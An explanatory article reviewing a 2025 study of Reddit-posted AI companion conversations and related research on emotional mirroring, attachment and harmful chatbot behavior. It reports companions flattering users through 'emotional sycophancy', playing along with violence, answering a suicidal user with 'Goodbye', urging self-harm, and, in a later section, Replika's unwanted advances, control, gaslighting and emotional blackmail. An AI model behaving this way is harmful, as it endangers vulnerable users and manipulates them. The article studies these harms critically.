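# "Illusions of Intimacy": emotional mirroring and toxic patterns in AI companion conversations

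## The study and the conversations it analyzed

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, romantic partner or role-play character. Services such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai are best known for this use. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) asked how these chatbots respond to users' emotions, and what psychological and social risks follow. They analyzed screenshots of conversations that users had posted on Reddit. They mainly found that the emotions in the chatbots' messages tracked those of the users, and that the chatbots usually went along when users' messages turned sexual or violent.

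Minh Duc Chu, Patrick Gerard, Kshitij Pawar, Charles Bickham and Kristina Lerman wrote "Illusions of Intimacy" at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Most earlier researchers had relied on interviews, surveys and users' own reports. Because what people report about a relationship can differ a good deal from what happened in it, Chu and colleagues studied the conversations themselves.

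Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social interactions with large language models, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The share is probably higher among teenagers. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026) cites a 2025 Common Sense Media report in which 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

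### Why a matched emotion might matter

The study draws on two ideas from psychology. One is emotional mimicry, in which people tend to copy the emotional expressions of those they are with, such as by returning a smile. This helps them get along. In *Artificial Intimacy*, an essay for general readers, Lerman and Chu describe such mirroring as one way infants bond with caregivers and partners grow close. A text chatbot has no facial expressions, so the authors looked for mirroring in its words. Emotional mirroring here means responding to an expressed emotion with the same or a similar one.

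The other idea is the interpersonal process model of intimacy, which the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in the 1980s. In this model, two people build closeness step by step. One discloses something personal, such as a fear about work, and the other responds with understanding, validation and care. If the first person feels understood, they are likely to disclose more, and the cycle starts again.

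These ideas predict slightly different replies. Someone who mimics will answer grief with grief, whereas someone who is responsive in Reis and Shaver's sense might answer it with calm. The most important step in their model is feeling understood, but the screenshots contain only disclosures and replies, and Chu and colleagues did not survey the users. They do mention earlier research in which people felt less understood once they knew that an AI had written the sympathetic reply. They infer the "intimacy" of the title by reasoning that the chatbots' replies may bring users closer because similar replies from another person tend to do so.

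Lerman and Chu point to training to explain why chatbots mirror users' emotions. Language models learn from vast amounts of human conversation, in which people constantly react to each other's feelings. Developers then fine-tune the models on the ratings of human annotators, who favor engaging, pleasant and affirming replies. But a program may not need such training to draw an emotional response. In the mid-1960s, a simple program called ELIZA, which mostly turned users' statements back into questions, drew surprisingly emotional responses from users.

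### From Reddit posts to conversation turns

Chu and colleagues collected posts and comments from January 2022 to December 2023 in about ten Reddit forums devoted to AI companions. After removing bot accounts and deleted material, they had 321,273 posts and 1,920,735 comments. The posts included 107,033 images, of which 39,554 (37%) were screenshots of chatbot conversations.

The authors used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a language model that also takes images as input, to find those screenshots and read them. Chat apps look different, so the authors wrote separate instructions for each forum's usual layout. The published prompt tells the model to label a bubble near the right edge with a lighter grey fill as the user's and one near the left edge with a darker fill as the chatbot's, and to copy out the messages from top to bottom. Each bubble counts as one turn. The authors joined consecutive turns from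 the same speaker into a "macro turn" so that they could pair what the user wrote with the chatbot's reply. They kept only dialogues with at least one turn from each side.

The resulting corpus contains 216,345 turns. Each dialogue is short because it includes only the part of a chat that fits on a phone screen. The average is 5.47 turns, about three of them by the chatbot.

Three annotators checked the extraction on 200 screenshots from different forums and layouts. By majority judgment, the model had copied the text correctly in 98.9% of cases, put the turns in the right order in 92.6% and named the right speaker in 88.9%. The speaker errors are the most worrying, because the whole study depends on knowing who wrote what and roughly one label in nine was wrong. Some of these errors would only blur the difference between users and chatbots, but others could make mirroring appear where there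 was none. If the model attributes the second of a user's two angry messages to the chatbot, it will look like an angry reply. The authors do not estimate how often this happened.

About 87% of the images came from the forums r/CharacterAI and r/Replika, so the findings about "AI companions" mostly concern Character.AI and Replika. Roughly another 9% came from three forums whose names refer to unfiltered or sexual chat (r/CharacterAi_NSFW, r/CharacterAI_No_Filter and r/Replika_uncensored).

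### Two versions of the paper

"Illusions of Intimacy" changed heavily during 2025, so people who cite it may have different texts in mind. The June 2025 version covers over 30,000 conversations and devotes much of its results to what the authors call toxic human-AI relationships. The November 2025 version has a different title and a narrower sample of 17,822 dialogues. The authors chose dialogues in which the user showed an emotional spike, meaning a turn that an emotion classifier scored above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale for at least one emotion.

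That is about 45% of the screenshots. The November results therefore cover only what a chatbot does once a user has expressed something strongly, not how often users do so or how the chatbot behaves during small talk, which makes up much of what people posted.

The statistics also improved. In the June version, the authors relied mainly on p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. With 200,000 turns, even a trivial difference will produce a tiny p-value. In the November version, they added effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is. They also introduced the term "emotional sycophancy" for a chatbot's habit of matching and validating a user's emotions even when the exchange is harmful. Where the two versions disagree, the November figures deserve more weight.

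The last revision is dated 22 December 2025. The June version has the copyright line of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the link to its code contains the initials of that association's conference on web and social media, so the authors presumably intended it for that conference. The paper does not seem to have been published there or in any journal. The Information Sciences Institute lists *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) as a preprint.

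### Who takes part in the forums

Reddit does not publish its users' ages or genders, so Chu and colleagues inferred them with a method that Isaac Waller and Ashton Anderson introduced in 2021 to study political polarization on Reddit. The method characterizes a forum by the other forums its members visit.

The authors first gathered data from 392 more forums on relationships, mental health and many other subjects, with 9.2 million users in total. They built a network linking each user to every forum where that person had posted or commented, with heavier links for more activity. The node2vec algorithm then used random walks through this network to assign each forum a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with many dimensions. Forums that share many users end up close together.

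Next they built an axis for each trait from seed pairs, which are pairs of forums on similar subjects that differ mainly in that trait. For age, one pair was r/AskMen and r/AskMenOver30. Subtracting the first forum's vector from the second's gives a vector that points roughly from younger to older. They averaged the vectors from several such pairs and scaled the result to length one to get the age axis, *u*. A forum with vector *v* gets the age score *v* · *u*, the projection that measures how far it lies in the "older" direction. They built the axes for gender, coping style, extroversion and addiction in the same way.

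On these axes, the companion forums came out younger, more male and closer to the maladaptive end of coping than forums about human relationships. "Illusions of Intimacy" defines the coping axis with three pairs of seed forums, including r/SuicideWatch against r/Meditation and r/selfharm against r/Mindfulness. A forum scores as maladaptive if its membership resembles that of the crisis forums more than that of the meditation forums, so the score is not a clinical finding. People who post about self-harm are probably also younger than people who post about mindfulness, so part of the coping result could reflect the age difference.

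The summary "young men" overstates the gender result. In the November version, the difference between companion forums and forums about romantic relationships was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). With only about ten companion forums, the test could easily have missed a real difference, so the result does not show that there is none. The other comparison group, forums on non-romantic human relationships, includes r/Mommit and r/breastfeeding, so one would expect companion forums to be younger and more male than that group.

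The addiction result changed between the versions. In June, the authors had found no strong or consistent pattern. They also classified one pair of seeds inconsistently, giving r/cripplingalcoholism and r/alcoholicsanonymous as their example of a coping pair in the body of the June text but listing them under addiction in the appendix.

A second analysis in the June version examined shared users directly. Of the links from companion forums to other forums, 40.8% led to mental health communities, 34.7% to other companion forums and 24.5% to forums on human relationships. The authors conclude that people come to these forums mainly for coping and support, more than for novelty or dating. That comparison may be unreliable because the authors' list has more than 80 mental health forums and only 39 on relationships, so there were more mental health forums to link to.

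The cluster that contains the companion forums also includes r/lonely, r/introvert, r/socialanxiety and r/MeetPeople, which suggests shyness and loneliness at least as much as illness.

These findings describe forums and can't be applied to individual members. A forum can lean young even if many of its members are fifty. The profile also covers everyone who ever posted or commented there, and the people who uploaded screenshots may differ from that larger group. Lerman and Chu write that this kind of analysis "is still evolving and needs further validation".

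### What kind of sample this is

Users chose which conversations to post, and people seldom post dull ones. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus over-represents extreme and boundary-pushing exchanges, and that their results apply to publicly shared logs. Any rate they report, such as the share of dialogues with harmful content, is therefore a rate among posted conversations and could be far from the rate in ordinary use.

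"Illusions of Intimacy" compares each chatbot reply with the message before it, which only partly avoids this problem. A user who writes something outrageous has more reason to post the exchange on the forum if the chatbot gives an outrageous answer than if it deflects blandly. This selection would make chatbots look more reactive than they are, and the data provide no way to correct for it.

The excerpts are also short. Five or six messages can show how a chatbot reacts to a remark, but they reveal almost nothing about an attachment that grows over months or a user who slowly withdraws from friends. A screenshot may also omit the character description or earlier scenes that would mark an exchange as role-play. The authors call for future work on full chat histories that users volunteer.

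The chatbots in the study are also older ones. The earliest conversations date from January 2022, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the latest from the end of 2023. Companion use has since spread to other products. *My Boyfriend is AI*, a 2025 study of the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, describes a community of more than 27,000 members where ChatGPT is a prominent topic. According to the study, companionship there tends to begin by accident, while people are using a chatbot for something else. Such people would mostly be absent from forums for dedicated companion apps.

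*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper with the same first author but different co-authors, studied how companions respond to vulnerable users over the course of a conversation. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika asked questions and stayed present, and Character.AI had no dominant strategy. But all three gave less weight to replies that would introduce what the paper calls "corrective friction", such as probing or challenging the user. The method is different, so this does not confirm the 2025 figures, but it makes it less likely that the agreeableness in the old screenshots was only a quirk of early models.

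## How closely the chatbots followed users' emotions

Chu and colleagues found a fairly loose link between the emotion in a user's message and the emotion in the chatbot's reply. The link is tighter when users express an emotion strongly, and tighter for joy and love than for anger or fear. The screenshots can't show whether this mirroring makes people attached to a chatbot, but several recent experiments are relevant to that question.

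### Scoring the emotions

The authors ran every turn through a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa. The classifier's developer had trained it on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people had labeled with 27 emotions or as neutral. It gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The authors kept the scores for eight emotions, which were joy, sadness, disgust, fear, surprise, anger, love and optimism.

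Each emotion score is the classifier's confidence that a message expresses that emotion. "Illusions of Intimacy" uses it to measure intensity, which is fine as a rough guide, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean a message is twice as angry as one that scores 0.4. The score also depends only on wording. In the June version of the paper, the words most typical of users included "wtf", "bro" and "fuck", while chatbots narrated gestures such as smiling, nodding and chuckling. A joking "wtf" could easily score as anger and a narrated smile as joy, so some of the emotional difference between users and chatbots may be a difference in writing habits.

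An invented exchange shows how the authors used the scores. A user writes that their manager blamed them for someone else's mistake, and the chatbot calls this outrageous. The user then admits to feeling miserable, and the chatbot sympathizes and predicts a better day tomorrow. The user thanks it warmly, and it replies cheerfully. The scores below are also invented.

| Emotion | User's 1st message | 1st reply | User's 2nd message | 2nd reply | User's 3rd message | 3rd reply |
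|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sadness | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Optimism | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Joy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Over the whole dialogue, the user averages 0.30 for anger and the chatbot 0.10. The user's message and the chatbot's reply share the same strongest emotion in the first and last pairs, but in the middle pair the user's is sadness and the chatbot's is optimism. The reply to the user's first emotional spike, the angry opening message, scores 0.30 for anger, which is 0.20 above the chatbot's average.

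A chatbot's messages can be less angry than the user's overall, yet still get angrier than is usual for the chatbot right after the user sends an angry message. Both patterns appear in the real data.

### Comparing whole dialogues

In the November version, chatbots' average scores were 0.076 lower than users' for anger and 0.064 lower for disgust, but 0.020 higher for optimism. "Illusions of Intimacy" uses Cliff's delta to judge the size of such differences. Delta is the probability that a randomly chosen chatbot score is higher than a randomly chosen user score, minus the probability that it is lower. A delta of 0 means that neither tends to be higher, and 1 means that the chatbot's score is always higher.

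"Illusions of Intimacy" uses 0.147, in either direction, as the threshold for a small effect. Only optimism (0.254) and love (0.148) reach it, while anger, joy and disgust fall just short, at 0.132 to 0.136. The gap between 0.136 and 0.148 is trivial, so optimism is probably best seen as the one clear difference and the others as slight. Love reaches the threshold even though the averages for chatbots and users are equal to three decimal places. That can happen if chatbots usually sound a little more affectionate than users while a few users are extremely affectionate.

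The November sample included only dialogues in which the user showed an emotional spike, whatever the chatbot did. This raises the users' averages and would make chatbots look calmer even if both sides were equally emotional in general. The June version, which did not select dialogues this way, also found less anger and disgust in chatbots, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The finding that chatbots were more optimistic than users is more convincing, because the selection would tend to shrink that difference.

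Averages ignore the order of events. To compare how emotions developed, the authors used dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition that lines up two sequences even when one lags behind the other. Each side of a dialogue becomes a sequence with one set of eight scores per macro turn. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the user's *i*th set and the chatbot's *j*th. The algorithm then works through the grid of all such pairs, adding up the cheapest way to reach each cell:

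*D*(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*i*, *j*) + min{*D*(*i*−1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j*−1), *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1)}

The last cell gives the distance between the two sequences. On anger alone, the invented user and chatbot are 0.6 apart.

To test whether real distances were unusually small, the researchers compared them with distances in shuffled pairs, which matched users with chatbots from other people's dialogues. If the invented user were paired with a chatbot that stayed calm until an outburst of 0.6 in its last reply, the distance would be 1.5. On average, real pairs were closer than shuffled ones by 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If both sets of distances followed bell curves with the same spread, a random real pair would be closer than a random shuffled pair about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

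That is a substantial effect, but the baseline is easy to beat. It pairs users with chatbots from other dialogues, so a shared subject alone would bring the real pairs closer together. A typical screenshot also has only about three replies, so there isn't much of a trajectory to follow.

Time warping also can't show who is following whom. In the June version, the authors wrote that users were the first to show a spike in seven of the eight emotions, and concluded that users typically set the tone. The counts in their appendix don't support this. Users lead in five emotions in the first turn, but chatbots lead in all eight in the second and have more first spikes for every emotion over the first four turns combined. This is partly because chatbots wrote more of the turns, but the counts are still hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots mainly react.

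### Comparing each message with its reply

For the turn-by-turn comparison, the authors labeled each message and each reply with its strongest emotion and counted the combinations in an eight-by-eight table. A chi-squared test measures how far such counts depart from what one would expect if the two labels were unrelated. The result was 11,105, which sounds enormous. But chi-squared grows in proportion to the number of pairs, and there were roughly 49,000. Cramér's *V* corrects for this:

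*V* = √(χ² / (*n* × (*k* − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *k* is the number of emotions. The denominator, 49,000 × 7 = 343,000, is the largest possible value of chi-squared. The observed value is about 3% of that, and the square root of this ratio gives a *V* of 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1.

If all eight emotions were equally common and the chatbot's mismatches were spread evenly over the other seven, a *V* of 0.180 would mean that the reply matched the user's emotion about 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. After emotional spikes, *V* rose to 0.230, which would correspond to about 33%. These percentages are only illustrations, because the real emotions are not equally common. By Cohen's usual benchmarks, adjusted for a table of this size, 0.180 is just short of a large effect, but a chatbot could reach that value and still miss the user's emotion most of the time.

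*V* also reflects any regular pattern between users' and chatbots' emotions, whether or not the emotions match. It would be just as high if chatbots always answered sadness with optimism as if they always answered it with sadness.

The June version of "Illusions of Intimacy" uses regression to estimate how much a reply's score for an emotion rises with the user's score for the same emotion. The slope was 0.333 for joy and 0.308 for love, but only 0.113 for anger and 0.068 for surprise. If a user's joy score rises by 0.6, the reply's rises by about 0.2, whereas the same increase in anger raises the reply's anger score by less than 0.07. Slopes this far below 1 suggest that the chatbots dampen users' emotions, although the June text describes them as amplifying those emotions. Classifier errors tend to push slopes toward zero, so the true slopes may be somewhat steeper.

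The November regression also tested whether an emotion in users' messages was associated with different emotions in the chatbots' replies. When users were sadder, the replies became more optimistic and less joyful. This looks more like an attempt to comfort someone than strict emotional mirroring, so it better fits the intimacy model's idea of a responsive partner.

One of the June results has little value as evidence. "Illusions of Intimacy" reports that the cosine similarity between a message's eight emotion scores and those of its reply averaged 0.46, significantly above zero. But emotion scores can't be negative, so their cosine similarity can't be either, and the test was almost certain to succeed.

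### After an emotional spike

"Illusions of Intimacy" tests mirroring most directly at the user's first emotional spike. It compares the emotion levels in the chatbot's reply with the chatbot's averages for the dialogue, and checks whether the matching emotion rose more than the others.

| User's emotion | Rise in the same emotion above the chatbot's dialogue average | Rise beyond that of the other emotions |
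|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| Love | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Sadness | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| Optimism | 0.045 | 0.048 |
| Disgust | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Surprise | 0.023 | 0.023 (no star) |
| Fear | 0.021 (no star) | 0.022 |
| Anger | 0.019 | 0.017 |

A star in the paper's table marks a p-value below 0.00625, which is 0.05 divided by eight to allow for eight tests. The paper reports significant results for all eight emotions, but the table has no star for fear on the first test or for surprise on the second. The missing stars could be typographical errors, though fear was rare in the corpus and might well have missed the threshold. It is safer to say that six emotions pass both tests.

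These rises are small compared with the 0.5 that a user's message needs to count as a spike. Classifier scores tend to cluster near the ends of the scale, so an average rise of 0.084 probably means that about one reply in twelve became clearly joyful, rather than that every reply became slightly happier. The method may also understate the effect. If the dialogue average includes the reply itself, then in a dialogue with three replies the rise over the other two is 1.5 times the measured rise.

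During spikes, first-person singular pronouns rose from 6.0% to 7.8% of users' words, which "Illusions of Intimacy" interprets as a sign of self-disclosure. The effect is small (0.138 standard deviations), and people also use "I" in sentences that reveal nothing personal.

In writing style, however, the chatbots did not move toward users' rates of function words such as pronouns and articles, as psychologists often find people do when they get along. This makes it less likely that the chatbots were simply echoing users' phrasing.

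### The case for "emotional sycophancy"

"Illusions of Intimacy" attributes these results to "emotional sycophancy", which it traces to training on human ratings. This explanation fits the findings that chatbots return positive emotions most strongly, match users' emotions more closely when users are most emotional, and continue to match them in exchanges where a friend might object.

Sycophancy implies more agreement than is good for the user, and the emotion scores can't show that. People mirror each other's emotions too. Two friends texting about a breakup would probably often match each other's sadness, but "Illusions of Intimacy" doesn't include the same tests on conversations between humans. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether a *V* of 0.180 is higher or lower than we should expect from a good friend.

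Matching emotion labels can also come from the subject or the scene. The June version found that users' and chatbots' messages overlapped almost completely in meaning, as one would expect if both stick to the same topic. If a user starts a sword fight in a role-play, both characters will sound angry without either validating the other. The same goes for quarrels. In one of the paper's examples, a user swears at a chatbot and it screams back in rage. The classifier would presumably find anger on both sides, even though the chatbot isn't flattering the user.

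The term is easier to defend if it means only that chatbots seldom push back. Whether they do depends on the content of their replies, which emotion scores don't measure.

### Whether responsive chatbots cause attachment

Chu and colleagues did not measure any user's attachment, so evidence that matching emotions leads to intimacy has to come from other studies. Experiments show that a chatbot's manner affects how close people feel to it. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) report two such experiments, run in Italy. In the first, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, 163 people chatted for eight minutes with a chatbot that was either warm and empathetic, factual, or left on its default settings. People who talked to the warm chatbot felt closer to it and more understood.

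The second experiment, with 158 people, added personal questions. These led people to disclose more. Greater disclosure went with seeing the chatbot as more responsive, which went with feeling closer to it. Reis and Shaver's model predicts this sequence. Telari and colleagues varied the chatbot's style and questions but not disclosure or perceived responsiveness, so the evidence for the sequence is correlational.

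Companion users know they are talking to a machine, which can also limit how close they feel to it. In the randomized trials of *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, the AI did better than human partners in deep conversations only if participants believed it was human. When they thought it was an AI, they wrote shorter replies but still felt closer to it than at the start, according to The Debrief.

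These encounters were brief, and attachment takes longer. The best longer-term evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that were more or less "relationship-seeking", and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled how relationship-seeking the model was with a "steering vector", a list of numbers that shifts its replies toward warmth when added to its internal activity and toward cold formality when subtracted.

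People who used the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher than those who used the colder ones on a 100-point measure of separation distress, meaning sadness when conversations ended. They scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 2 to 3 points higher on relying on the AI and on disclosing personal things. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better after the month.

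People initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but this gap shrank to 4 points while separation distress kept rising. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as people wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. However, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their AI at the end, and on average users of the warm versions were no more likely to do so than users of the cold ones. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth and fell when the model was too warm.

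This trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects attachment. It doesn't show that emotional mirroring is responsible, because the warm versions differed in several ways. They joked, expressed feelings of their own, claimed life experiences and showed interest in the user. Isolating the effect of mirroring would require varying the matching of emotions and holding the rest fixed. *Listening and Mirroring* (2026) comes close to this design by separately varying virtual-reality counselors' attentive speech and their copying of body language. However, it had only 20 participants, and neither factor is quite the same as matching an emotion in text. In the experiments in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, people warmed to a chatbot that shared one of their personality traits, which is a different kind of mirroring.

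Studies of dependence and heavy use also leave cause and effect unclear. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, such as withdrawal symptoms. A good relationship might lead to dependence, or people prone to dependence might rate the relationship more highly. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes mixed results from a randomized trial lasting several weeks, with more reliance and loneliness among heavy or emotionally expressive users and short-term relief among others. Even in a randomized trial, people usually decide how much to chat, and lonely people may chat more.

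In a critical review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo judged the research by attachment theory's definition of attachment. As Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, an attached person wants to stay near the other, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the 12 studies don't show attachment in this sense or a distinct behavioral addiction.

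The review is not exhaustive. The records of its original search were lost, so the team had to reconstruct the set of studies, which included robots, simple scripted chatbots and modern language models. The review also found only a lack of evidence for such attachment, which leaves open whether it exists. Harvard D3, an institute that studies digital technology, takes nearly the opposite view and describes AI companions as "hyper attachment objects". It cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Those users had chosen Replika, though, and feeling close is only part of what the reviewers require as evidence of attachment.

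Of the behaviors in the reviewers' definition, Kirk and colleagues have evidence on separation distress and on the wish to discuss problems with the AI, which is something like turning to it in distress. They did not test whether people used the AI as a secure base.

Long relationships may also work in ways that a month's trial or a screenshot can't capture. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romances with AI, recruited from a Chinese-language online community. They concluded that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it, which helps some people and harms others. The regression slopes in "Illusions of Intimacy" show no sign of this intensification from one message to the next. It could still build up over months if a companion never gives its user a reason to feel differently, but so far the evidence for that comes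 from interviews.

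## Abusive, sexual and controlling behavior in the conversations

About a quarter of the dialogues contained insults, violence, sexual content or talk of self-harm, and the chatbots usually played along with users who wrote this. Chu and colleagues see this as the harmful side of emotional sycophancy. But most of their figures concern what users wrote. The evidence on companions that insult, pressure or try to control users comes mainly from other studies.

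### How often harmful content appeared

"Illusions of Intimacy" ran users' emotional spikes through OpenAI's moderation model, which scores a text from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of harm. The study used four of these kinds and counted any score above 0.5.

| Kind of harm | Share of dialogues |
|---|---|
| Harassment | 13.53% |
| Violence | 10.47% |
| Sexual content | 7.93% |
| Self-harm | 0.75% |
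| Any of the four | 26.78% |

The four shares add up to 32.68%, so some dialogues fell into more than one category. If the percentages refer to the 17,822 dialogues in the November sample, about 4,770 contained something harmful, but only about 134 involved self-harm.

Like the emotion scores, the harm scores depend only on wording. A fictional fight can therefore score as violence, and erotic role-play can score as sexual content even if the user is an adult who pays for it. The two dominant topics in the corpus were role-play as fictional characters and romantic or sexual scenes, so much of the 26.78% is probably fiction. "Illusions of Intimacy" doesn't separate fiction from sincere messages.

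The figure for sexual content may be too low for a different reason. The authors selected the November sample using eight emotions, which do not include desire.

Users' angry and disgusted messages were more likely than others to score as harassment or violence. That is unsurprising, since the emotion classifier and the moderation model probably react to many of the same words.

### Who started it

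According to the June version of the paper, users "overwhelmingly initiate" harmful exchanges. This claim is based on a table of how often users' and chatbots' harm scores first passed 0.5 at each of four turns. Users have higher counts at the first turn, but over all four turns, chatbots have higher totals for harassment (2,339 to 1,947) and violence (1,909 to 1,476). The totals for sexual content are nearly equal (1,262 and 1,268), and users have a clearly higher total only for self-harm (164 to 70).

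These sums don't prove that chatbots started more of the harassment and violence, because the authors don't fully explain how they counted. If they counted only the first harmful message in each dialogue, then chatbots did start somewhat more of the harassment and violence visible in the screenshots. If they counted each speaker's first harmful message separately, a dialogue in which the user threatens the chatbot and the chatbot threatens back would add one to both totals, and the totals wouldn't show who went first.

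Chatbots also wrote more of the turns, about 55%. They account for 55% of the harassment counts and 56% of the violence counts, roughly what we would expect if messages from either side were equally likely to cross the threshold. Errors in labeling the speakers would also make the two sides look more alike than they were.

Even a perfect count couldn't settle who starts the abuse, because a screenshot often begins in the middle of a conversation. The first insult shown may be a reply to an earlier one that was cut off. Many companion apps also let users pick or write a character. If a user picks a sadistic villain, the chatbot may make the first threat, but the user has more or less requested that behavior.

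In the June version, average scores for harassment and sexual content did not differ significantly between users and chatbots, another result that doesn't fit the picture of abusive users and polite chatbots. With more than 30,000 conversations, a large difference would have been hard to miss. Chatbots did score lower than users for violence and self-harm.

### How the chatbots replied

In the November version, the authors gave GPT-4.1 a few examples and had it sort chatbots' replies to users' harmful messages into types. They adapted the types from a 2018 study by Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser of how conversational systems respond to sexual harassment.

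Chatbots played along in 60–70% of their replies to sexual and violent messages and in about 45% of their replies to harassment. Refusals and deflections each made up less than 10% of replies, except that polite refusals made up about 12% when the user mentioned self-harm.

GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels only 61.3% of the time, so these percentages are rough. Suppose it labels 65 out of 100 replies as playing along. If it correctly labels 90% of the replies that play along but also gives that label to half of the others, the true number is about 38. If those rates are 75% and 35%, the true number is 75. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 makes each kind of error.

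"Illusions of Intimacy" also reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.62 (Gwet's AC1). Correcting for chance can't raise agreement, so this figure and the previous one must come from different comparisons, and the 0.62 offers little reassurance.

Playing along seems to have been common and outright refusal uncommon. The apparent improvement for self-harm is much less certain. If there were about 134 such dialogues with one reply each, the difference between 9% and 12% would be four replies.

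Playing along also covers very different replies. In one of the paper's examples of violence, a user says they murdered the chatbot's entire family, and the chatbot calls the user a monster and says it is very angry. This reply continues the story but condemns the act, as a character in a novel might. Few people would want the chatbot to stop the story there and give a warning.

The self-harm example is far worse. A user writes that nobody would miss them and that they will try to end their life that night. The chatbot answers, "Goodbye". The user may have been speaking as a character, but the chatbot couldn't reliably tell, and a wrong guess could lead to a death. The reply expresses neither despair nor comfort, so it isn't emotional mirroring either.

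"Illusions of Intimacy" suggests that the chatbots' training to keep a story going overrides their safety training. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A test would require comparing models with different training, or the same model inside and outside a role-play.

Other forum members often treated harmful chatbot messages as jokes. In the June version, the authors grouped comments on such messages into clusters by topic. The largest theme, humor and entertainment, made up 25% of the clusters. After one chatbot told a user to kill themselves, a commenter replied that it was the user's own fault for being "an uncultured swine". When another chatbot offered ideas for torture devices, someone demanded the follow-up. The share of commenters who were joking could be higher or lower than 25%, because that figure counts clusters. People who found the messages upsetting may have said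 nothing or left the forum.

### Control and manipulation by the companion

Chu and colleagues had no category for possessiveness or control. The abstract of the June version mentions emotional manipulation, but they did not measure it. The moderation scores would be a poor substitute, because a companion's message such as "If you loved me, you'd stay home tonight" contains no threat, insult or sexual language and would probably score close to zero.

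In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied harmful behavior by the chatbot and left out abuse by users. Their data came from r/replika, the largest forum for Replika users, and ran from March 2017 to March 2023. After discarding images without usable text, they had 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users. They read each excerpt together with the post it came from, which often showed how the user had interpreted the exchange.

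Two researchers first coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, refining their categories as they went, until they had 13 kinds of harmful behavior. GPT-4o then coded the rest. The team found 10,371 excerpts with harmful behavior, or 29.3% of the total. Their breakdown covers 10,314 instances:

| Behavior by Replika | What it includes | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | Wrong facts, or false claims about itself | 1,931 | 18.7% |
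| Sexual misconduct | Advances the user rejects, sexual talk involving minors | 1,678 | 16.3% |
| Disregard | Dismissing the user's feelings or needs | 1,358 | 13.2% |
| Antisocial behavior | Acting out or encouraging theft, cruelty to animals, mass violence | 1,036 | 10.0% |
| Physical aggression | Acting out or trivializing hitting, choking, shooting | 825 | 8.0% |
| Verbal abuse | Insults and humiliation | 658 | 6.4% |
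| Control | Coercion, or open claims of dominance | 639 | 6.2% |
| Substance abuse | Acting out or encouraging drug use or heavy drinking | 468 | 4.5% |
| Privacy violations | Spying on the user, or implying it | 424 | 4.1% |
| Manipulation | Gaslighting, emotional blackmail, deception, pushing purchases | 365 | 3.5% |
| Infidelity | Attachment to, or sex with, someone else | 314 | 3.0% |
| Biased opinions | Prejudice about gender, race, religion or politics | 314 | 3.0% |
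| Self-harm and suicide | Encouraging, supporting or trivializing it | 304 | 2.9% |

The 29.3% measures something very different from Chu and colleagues' 26.78%. It covers misconduct by the chatbot, including factual errors, while theirs covers strong language by users.

The difference is clearest in the treatment of sex. The moderation model flags any explicit message, whereas Zhang and colleagues mainly counted cases in which the user had objected or asked the chatbot to stop. In one case, Replika kept making advances after a user had plainly said they weren't interested in sex. After an outcry over such behavior, the company shut down Replika's erotic role-play feature in early 2023, then restored it for some users a month later.

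Control and manipulation together account for 1,004 instances, about 10% of the harmful behavior and less than 3% of all excerpts. Zhang and colleagues distinguish overt control, as when Replika wrote that it would do anything to make the user stay, from subtler manipulation, such as showing jealousy when a user talks about human relationships.

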